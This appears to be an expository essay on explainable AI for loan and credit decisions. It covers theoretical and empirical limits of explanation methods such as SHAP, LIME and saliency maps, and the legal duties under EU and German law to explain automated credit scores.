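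Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants have a clean credit record. Of these, 90% would repay, compared with 30% of the others, so 60% would repay overall. A decision scores 1 if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't, and 0 otherwise. Without the records, the best policy is to approve everyone, which scores 0.6 on average. An ideal loan officer who sees the records approves the applicants with clean records and refuses the rest, for an average score of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.8$.

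Now add a model's prediction $\hat{Y}$, computed from the inputs $X$, and an explanation $Z$, computed from the inputs and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation is worth nothing to the ideal officer:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof is short. A fixed procedure turns the inputs and the prediction into the explanation, so anyone who knows the first two could work out the third. Learning it therefore can't change what they believe about the applicant:

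$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

With the same beliefs, the officer takes the same action and gets the same score. The formal version of this argument uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing information can never make it more valuable. $Z$ is computed only from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, so adding it can't raise the score. It can't lower the score either, because the officer can always ignore it. By the same reasoning, the prediction itself can't improve the score of an ideal officer who sees all of the model's inputs.

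The theorem shows that an ideal officer would gain nothing from SHAP or LIME, so when such an explanation helps a real officer, it makes up for a human limitation. The officer may fail to extract the information in the inputs, or may reach the right beliefs and still choose badly. The theorem doesn't cover explanations that add new information. If the bank telephoned the applicant's employer and included the answer in its explanation, even an ideal officer could gain from it.

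Guo and colleagues then define three values of an explanation:

- The **theoretic value** is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the most that anyone could gain from using the inputs perfectly. In the example it is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. It depends on the task alone and is the same for every explanation method.
- The **human-complementary value** is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. $R_{A^H}$ is the best score an ideal reasoner could get from knowing only those decisions. An officer who already approves exactly the applicants with clean records leaves nothing to gain. An officer whose decisions have no connection with repayment leaves the whole 0.2.
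- The **behavioural value** is the difference in average score between people who get the explanation and people who don't. Only an experiment can measure it, and it may be negative.

In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Using a large collection of hospital records and X-rays, the researchers estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, which is the most the score could improve and roughly a quarter of the score without any information. No doctor took part, and the 0.5 is illustrative, so the maximum gain could be higher or lower in a real clinic.

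They also estimated how much a reasoner could learn about the disease from each of four kinds of explanation alone. Similar past cases were more informative than SHAP or LIME, but all four kinds fell well short of 0.12. Simulated decisions, which the researchers derived from radiologists' reports, left almost all of the 0.12 unused, and the explanations alone supplied little of what was missing. Most of the possible gain was in the X-ray itself, so an explanation could help mainly by getting the doctor to see more in the image.

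The framework makes sense of some conflicting results from older experiments. On the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and the measured effects were also tiny, between −0.02 and 0.01. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were poor judges on their own and had much more to gain. Heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 0.10, and similar past reviews raised it by 0.08. However, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07, so most of the benefit may have had little to do with what the explanations revealed about the model.

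A designer could use these values to avoid pointless experiments. A hospital, for example, could first observe how people decide without explanations to find out whether they are missing anything an explanation might supply.

### Advice that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simpler account of why gains are rare. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI advises that a maze has a way through and explains this by drawing a line from the entrance to the exit. Finding a route may take a long search, but a person can check this one just by following the line. If the line crosses a wall, the person knows the explanation is wrong and can solve that maze without the AI. This could produce complementary performance even if the AI were less accurate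 than the person.

Some problems in computer science have the same asymmetry, with solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Checking a proposed solution can confirm that it works, but a failed check may not show that the problem has no solution. For example, a proposed path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, because there may be another route.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies and classified each explanation by whether it let people verify the AI's answer. The explanations did so in five tasks, including the maze and some questions whose answers people could check against a passage of text. In all five, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but participants did as well without the explanations. The pattern is clear, but the researchers classified the explanations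 themselves after the results were known, and it is easier to call an explanation checkable when one already knows that it helped.

Most of the explanations in the list were feature attributions, which describe how the model reached its answer. That is rarely enough to determine whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. This directly challenges Rudin's view of what matters, but only for the decision-maker. Even a perfectly faithful account of the toy lender's score would not help the officer judge whether the applicant will repay. An auditor looking for faults in the model would still need the account to be faithful.

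Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement. An explanation can help without proving anything, for instance by drawing attention to something in the inputs or warning that the model is unreliable in similar cases. They seem right, and the note about unusual apartments is a good example. The maze also fits their theorem. The route is already in the picture, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the line, but it saves a person the search. Checking is probably best understood as one especially effective way to make up for human limits.

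When a lender decides on a loan, nobody can verify that the applicant will repay, but a loan officer can check some of the information behind the recommendation, such as whether the recorded income matches the payslip. An explanation that points to the payslip is therefore likely to help the officer catch a different kind of mistake from one that gives income a Shapley value.

### Evidence for and against each option

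*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes changing the advice itself. Under this approach, called *evaluative AI*, the system gives evidence for and against each option the decision-maker is considering, and doesn't have to recommend one. A doctor might read that certain symptoms support disease A while a test result counts against it, and then read a similar list for disease B. Existing methods, such as feature attribution and similar past cases, would supply much of the evidence. Without a recommendation to accept, people should be less likely to stop thinking too early.

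One way to measure such evidence is the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, it is

$$\log \frac{p(e \mid h)}{p(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. At the imaginary bank, 75% of the people who would repay have a clean record, compared with 12.5% of those who wouldn't. A clean record is therefore six times as likely if the applicant will repay, so its weight is $\log 6$, or about 1.8. A blemished record has a weight of about −1.3. These weights concern the applicant's chance of repaying, whereas a Shapley value concerns the model's score. In practice, though, the system has to estimate the weights from a model of its own.

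Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this version in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who saw weighted evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation or those who got an explanation without a recommendation. They relied less on the AI, but under-reliance rose slightly. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions and participants engaged only superficially with the arguments on each side.

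Effort may explain the difference. Evidence on both sides can help only if people read and weigh it, which takes longer than accepting a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues had already tried highlighting the evidence for two competing answers and found no significant gain over highlighting the evidence for one. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the better choice when an organisation has to make large numbers of decisions. This probably applies to a lender with thousands of small applications, but a doctor with a difficult diagnosis may have the time to consider both sides.

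## How much does an explanation reveal about the model?

A loan officer can benefit from an explanation that reveals little about the model, as long as it draws attention to the right payslip. Auditors, developers and many applicants need more, because they want to know how the model behaves, including in cases they haven't seen. An explanation can fail them by misdescribing the model, or by fitting so many models that they can't conclude anything about this one.

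### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations called saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back. If a map depends on what the network has learned, this should change it beyond recognition.

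Some maps passed the test, including the simplest kind, which shows the *gradient*, or how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In another test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

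Saliency maps look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. The outline of a bird in such a map comes from the photograph, though a viewer may take it as a sign that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original test therefore can't show that a method is useless for every task or that its maps are correct. The test is most useful for ruling out a method before someone relies on it to find faults in a particular model.

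### Methods that contradict each other

Many analysts run several explanation methods on the same prediction, hoping they will agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving the same loan in another.

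Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. They measured, among other things, how many of the top inputs two explanations shared, and whether those inputs had the same rank and direction. On data about criminal defendants, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. In one exception to this disagreement, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches of a photograph very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

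The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so their explanations can disagree and both be accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods produce similar explanations. This would reduce some confusion for analysts, but it wouldn't show that the shared explanation is accurate.

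A better check is to apply an explanation method to a model whose workings are known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with a readable model of heart disease risk. A sampling version of SHAP came closer to the model's real ranking of inputs as it took more samples. LIME stopped improving early, and only about six of its ten strongest inputs were among the model's true top ten (an overlap of 0.45, measured as shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list).

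Explanations can also change for reasons that have little to do with the decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands, as a bank might replace exact ages with age ranges. With three bands, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically moved between inputs, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking. The top of the ranking never changed. Explanations could change substantially even when the prediction stayed the same. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs of LIME.

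### When SHAP does no better than guessing

People may not be able to learn what they want to know from an attribution, even if it is computed perfectly. For example, a positive Shapley value for an applicant's income doesn't imply that a higher income would raise the score.

The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only input is income. The Shapley value of income is then the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.1 above average gets a value of 0.1, whether a little more income would raise or lower the score.

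Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version for methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case in question.

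If a type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are, some model of that type can combine any attribution for an input with any response to small changes in that input. The proof constructs such a model by adjusting the output far from the applicant until the attribution comes out as required. The attribution therefore can't reveal which way the model responds nearby.

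Now imagine an auditor who uses attributions to judge whether a score rises or falls with income. Call the auditor's guaranteed chance of recognising a rising score the *specificity*, and the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one the *sensitivity*. "Guaranteed" means that the chance holds for every model of the given type. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The auditor could reach 1 by tossing a coin, which is right half the time in either case. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee more than 1.

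Real models might be easier to explain than the worst case a guarantee has to cover, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could show whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found that neither LIME nor SHAP fully captured the direction in which a model responds to a changed input.

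Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simple alternative, which is to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the inputs do. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect with a probability of 92%. For ten inputs that may change together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs. An auditor with access to the model can do that many, but an applicant who has only a printed explanation can't do any.

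*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that even in much simpler models, ordinary attributions can fail with just one group of correlated inputs. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of inputs can succeed where separate numbers for each input fail.

### What an explanation rules out

These theorems concern feature attribution. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework that also covers anchors and counterfactuals. In this framework, an explanation is evidence that narrows down what the model could be.

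The reader starts with some background knowledge, represented by a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that they consider possible. It might contain every decision tree, or only trees at most six questions deep. The actual model $f$ is somewhere in this set, and $x_0$ is the applicant's data. Once the reader knows the applicant's score, the models still possible are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

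Then the bank supplies an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$. The models still possible are now those that would have produced the same score and the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

An applicant may have many valid counterfactuals or anchors. In that case, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains every model that gives the right score and for which the supplied explanation is valid.

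Günther and colleagues call an explanation *non-trivial* if it excludes at least one model. This is a very weak requirement. For example, a decision tree's score is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An explanation that gives a zero gradient at an applicant's income of £30,000 is non-trivial because it excludes trees with a threshold at exactly £30,000. But the reader learns practically nothing from it, because trees with a threshold at £30,001 remain possible.

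To be *informative*, an explanation has to restrict what the model could do with other people. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases, and write $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S$ for all the lists of scores that models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ could give them. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

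In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one list of scores that was possible before. Otherwise, the reader could have drawn the same firm conclusions about other applicants from the score alone.

This requirement is still easy to meet. An explanation passes if it determines the scores in even a tiny region around the applicant, provided that other people could fall within that region. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

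How much an explanation reveals is also different from how faithful it is. A bank that explains a score of 0.4 by repeating that the score is 0.4 has given a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody learns anything from it. What the reader already knows matters too. If the model is linear, the score and the gradient together determine it completely, but a reader who already knew the gradient learns nothing from hearing it again.

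### Where the common methods fail

Most of the results in the table concern large families of models. "Uninformative" means that the method fails for every model in the family and almost every applicant, however large the sample. The theorems assume that inputs vary continuously and that every combination of values is possible.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even if their slopes are limited; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and can't change too fast; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
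| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one input each | Trees with limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with limited depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with limited depth; functions whose scores can't change too fast, if the reader also learns the counterfactual's score |
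| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | None of the families studied | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The failures have a common cause. If a family contains arbitrarily complicated models, someone can slightly alter any model that gives the right score to fit the explanation, without changing its scores for the sampled people. To match a gradient, they only need to bend the function in a region around the applicant too small to contain anyone in the sample. Gradients are therefore informative for linear functions but uninformative for functions that are linear apart from small wiggles.

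SHAP is also vulnerable, although it uses scores from much further away. Shapley values at $x_0$ depend only on the average score and the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the penny. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in their own tiny region that contains no such cases. The sampled people's scores can then be anything without affecting the Shapley values. The problem remains even for sums of one-input trees, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. The applicant learns how much their own income contributed, but nothing about how much a slightly different income would contribute.

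Limiting a tree's depth helps because a tree with at most $K$ questions on any path can produce at most $2^K$ different scores. Once the sample is large enough, a tree that fits everyone in it may be unable to fit the explanation as well. This proves that the explanation carries some information, though it could be very little for a tree 20 questions deep, which can produce up to about a million different scores.

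When inputs are correlated, SHAP can fail even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal, and functions that are constant on each square of a grid. To compute Shapley values, SHAP also uses the model's scores for combinations in which the inputs differ. No real person has such inputs, so one can change those scores to produce whatever Shapley values are needed without changing any real person's score.

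A counterfactual on its own reveals the model's decision for only one other case. If a bank shows that an applicant would have been approved on an income of £45,000, someone on £45,100 might still be refused. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, it also reveals that every case closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Practical software usually doesn't provide this guarantee, because ordinary search methods look for a close counterfactual without proving that there isn't a closer one.

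A counterfactual could instead come with a promise that raising the income further never undoes the approval. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that this alone does not make a counterfactual informative for continuous functions. The promise covers only people who match the counterfactual in everything except income, and a randomly chosen person almost never matches it exactly. It could still be useful to the applicant, who might change only their income. Informativeness measures what a reader learns about people in general, and recourse does not always require that.

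How much an explanation reveals also depends on whether the inputs are continuous. The toy lender has only four kinds of applicants, so the counterfactual "approved with a clean record" reveals the decision for everyone with both income and a clean record.

If one gradient, Shapley explanation or counterfactual is uninformative for a family of models, any finite number of them is too. The same holds for imperfect anchors that don't overlap. This is a problem for analysts who average many Shapley values to learn how a model works as a whole. The results don't depend on anyone trying to mislead the reader, and they assume that the bank has computed every explanation exactly. In practice, the computation adds error. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that LIME and the sampling version of SHAP may fail to recover a simple, valid explanation even when one exists, because they learn about the model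 only by randomly masking its inputs.

The result for anchors seems too harsh, however. Suppose 95% of applicants with a credit score of 649 or less get the prediction "bad loan". By the definition, this rule is uninformative for deep trees, because for any particular sample of those applicants and any choice of predictions for them, some deep tree satisfies the rule and makes those predictions. Yet if a loan officer picks one of these applicants at random, the prediction will be "bad loan" with a probability of 95%, which is useful to know. The framework counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave very probable conclusions to future research. So "uninformative" means that an explanation supports no firm conclusion about other cases, which matters more to someone who needs a guarantee than to someone who can act on a high probability.

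### An example with one input

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and a positive score means approval. Let $s(t)$ be the applicant's score after their income changes by $t$, in some convenient unit. Their present score is $s(0) = -0.4$, so the lender refuses the loan. The explanation is the gradient, which with one input is the slope, 0.1.

The obvious reading is that one more unit of income would raise the score to −0.3. But both of the following functions have a score of −0.4 and a slope of 0.1 at $t = 0$:

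$$s(t) = -0.4 + 0.1t + 0.5t^2 \qquad\qquad s(t) = -0.4 + 0.1t - 0.5t^2$$

At $t = 1$, the first gives 0.2, an approval, and the second gives −0.8, a clear refusal. With a sharper bend, approval could come at an income as close to the applicant's present one as we like. Unless we limit how sharply the function can bend, we can't infer anything from the slope about the decision at any other income.

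Now suppose the lender guarantees that the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceeds 0.2 in size. After $t$ units, the slope must then be between $0.1 - 0.2t$ and $0.1 + 0.2t$. Adding up the slopes along the way gives

$$-0.4 + 0.1t - 0.1t^2 \;\le\; s(t) \;\le\; -0.4 + 0.1t + 0.1t^2$$

for any increase in income. At $t = 1$, the score is between −0.4 and −0.2, so the lender would still refuse.

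This conclusion depends on the slope. If the applicant knew only the present score and the limit on bending, the function could be a straight line with a slope of 0.5, which would reach 0.1 at $t = 1$ and bring approval. The slope given in the explanation rules out that line.

If the slope itself could never exceed 0.3, the score at $t = 1$ could be at most −0.1, which is also a refusal. But this bound follows from the present score and the limit alone. The reported slope of 0.1 doesn't tighten this bound, because the slope could change immediately beyond the applicant's income. The table therefore requires a limit on how fast slopes change.

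The upper bound stays below zero until $t$ is about 1.56, so the applicant learns that any smaller raise is certain to end in refusal. The lower bound never rises above zero, so no raise is certain to bring approval, and the applicant doesn't learn how large a raise would be enough.

### Guarantees, debugging and exploration

Günther and colleagues suggest that the lender attach a local guarantee to each explanation, stating how fast the gradient can change within a certain distance of the applicant, rather than make such a promise about the whole model. If the slope changes by at most 0.2 per unit of income within two units of the applicant's income, the bounds above hold over that range, even if the function bends sharply elsewhere. With this guarantee, gradients become informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes.

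Other methods need different guarantees. A bank could state the maximum depth of its decision tree, prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one, or prove that an anchor has no exceptions. The bank has to give applicants the guarantee along with the explanation, because an applicant who doesn't know that the tree is shallow can't use that fact to draw conclusions.

Someone also has to show that the guarantee is true, either from the way the model was built or by a mathematical proof about it. Testing the model on more cases can't prove it, because a function can satisfy the guarantee at every tested point and still change sharply between them. This somewhat supports Rudin's case for readable models, because a model simple enough for a short guarantee may be simple enough to show to people directly.

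Günther and colleagues deny that their theorems make explanations useless. Developers who are debugging a model or exploring data need ideas about where to look, and they can check those ideas by other means. When LIME revealed that a classifier of newsgroup messages relied on the word "Posting", the researchers could count how often the word appeared in the training messages, and anyone with access to the classifier could delete the word from a message and run it again. A misleading explanation would have wasted some of their time. But an applicant who turns down a better-paid job because an explanation suggested that income didn't matter has no such way to check it.

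The theorems cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to later work. For tables, an auditor with access to the model can treat an attribution as a lead and test it with further queries. Applicants usually can't run the model themselves, so what they can safely conclude depends on the guarantees that come with the explanation.

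## What does the law entitle a person to be told?

Applicants who can't run a lender's model depend on what the lender has to disclose. In the European Union, this duty to disclose comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to automated decision-making can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

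Article 22 defines the decisions that trigger this additional right as those that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

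The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, because a person makes the final decision. A bank can say that its loan officer decided, and the credit bureau that supplied the score can say that it made no decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how, as a result, refused applicants in Germany were referred by the bank to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which referred them back to the bank. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population.

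The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that if a lender draws strongly on a score when deciding about a contract, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The bureau then owes the applicant an explanation, even if one of the lender's employees signed the refusal letter.

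### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

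An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving a woman meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision about her, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing the ruling did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled on this question on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22). Its press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A general brochure about credit scoring would therefore not be enough.

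Handing over the algorithm would not be enough either, because the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A bank could not meet its duty by sending an applicant all the weights of a neural network. A scorecard with five yes-or-no questions might meet it, since the Court objected to complexity and an applicant can understand a scorecard.

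The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the same judgment requires that applicants be able to understand which data played a part. If the toy lender tells an applicant only that a clean record would have brought approval, it leaves out income, which the model also uses. A bank that relied on a single counterfactual would therefore be taking a legal risk, and it would be safer to list the data as well.

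Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the information was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that believes this must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling leaves the decision about who sees what to an authority or a court, while Tomsett and colleagues would leave it to the system's owner.

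### What SCHUFA must explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with their stored data and a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the estimated probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how the procedure behind the scores worked (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

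The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. On SCHUFA's appeals, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of those judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing, so SCHUFA doesn't have to tell the claimants anything further for now.

The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the bureau has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, provided that the score really determined whether a company would deal with the person. The types include

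- general data, such as date of birth and the number of addresses someone has used in business
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- current use of credit
- the length of the credit history
- in some circumstances, data about the person's address.

SCHUFA can't refuse to give an explanation just by saying that its method is a business secret. Hesse adds in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) that the court found the 2023 letters inadequate for anyone who has the right to an explanation. A risk rating for each type of data shows, for example, that someone's payment history counted against them, but not whether a long credit history could have made up for it.

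How much detail SCHUFA has to give about the weighting is still undecided. The form also matters, because proven income counts for more in the toy lender's model when the applicant has a clean record, and a letter that gave income a single weight would be wrong for some applicants. Attributing a score to types of data is difficult for other technical reasons too, so a court order to disclose "the weighting" doesn't settle what the letter should contain.

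The court also made it easier to show that a score was decisive. An outsider can hardly prove how a bank used a score internally, and Rijo reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof. Under what Hubrig calls the "lightning and thunder rule", applicants now only have to show that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, and the court then presumes that the score was decisive.

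Dresden now has to check for each score whether the claimants meet this condition, and then decide how much SCHUFA must tell them. Two points in the claims were not precise enough for the Federal Court of Justice, so the claimants must reword them. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" at all. SCHUFA calculates this figure only for consumers themselves, so a lender seems unlikely to have relied on it.

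### No explanation without a decision

Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can find out how the scoring works only after it has harmed them. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what lowers their score has no right yet to be told the weighting.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar position in its ruling of 11 June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had requested a man's score from a credit bureau in 2019, and he asked the bureau for information in April 2021. The lower court found that such companies could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was too low, and it upheld an order that the bureau explain its scoring. The bureau's lawyers asked whether it was enough that the bureau might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

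The judges decided that it was not. They overturned the lower court's ruling, more than five years after the man's request, because that court had not established that anyone made a specific decision about him, or what effect it had on him. The German presumption would not have helped him either, unless the company had refused him something.

The wording of the GDPR partly supports these courts. It guarantees information about the logic "at least" where an automated decision exists, so organisations may say more in other cases but aren't clearly obliged to. People can still ask for their stored data even if they have suffered no harm, and can have mistakes corrected. These rights are probably more useful than knowing the weighting to someone whose record contains another person's unpaid bill, but they don't help someone whose score seems unreasonable even though the data is accurate.

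### Lenders' duties when a person decides

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026 and avoids some of these difficulties. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Article 18 gives consumers rights whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis for the decision. The loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't remove these rights.

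The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application has to tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender has to say that too, so the consumer knows they can ask about it.

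Germany implemented the EU's consumer credit directive through the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which also requires lenders to tell borrowers clearly when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer. Lenders need only mention the personalisation, so a borrower might learn that an algorithm helped set their interest rate without learning why the rate is high. A new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on the same day as the directive's rules. SCHUFA had already begun moving in the spring to a new score with twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent, but vzbv has collected complaints that consumers cannot follow the new score either.

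The EU's AI Act is broader, and requires different information for different people. It treats certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three layers of duties. First, the company that provides the system has to prepare technical documentation, mainly for authorities (Article 11). Second, that company has to make sure the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, can understand and supervise it (Articles 13 and 14). Third, the deployer has to explain decisions to the people affected by them (Article 86).

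Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. Under Article 14, the staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much. Explanations can increase overreliance, so a bank that added SHAP values to every recommendation could satisfy the wording about interpretation and still make oversight worse.

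Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. This right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 seems to fit decision support better than the GDPR does. For example, an account of the main elements should include a loan officer's telephone call to the applicant's employer, which an account of the model's logic would leave out.

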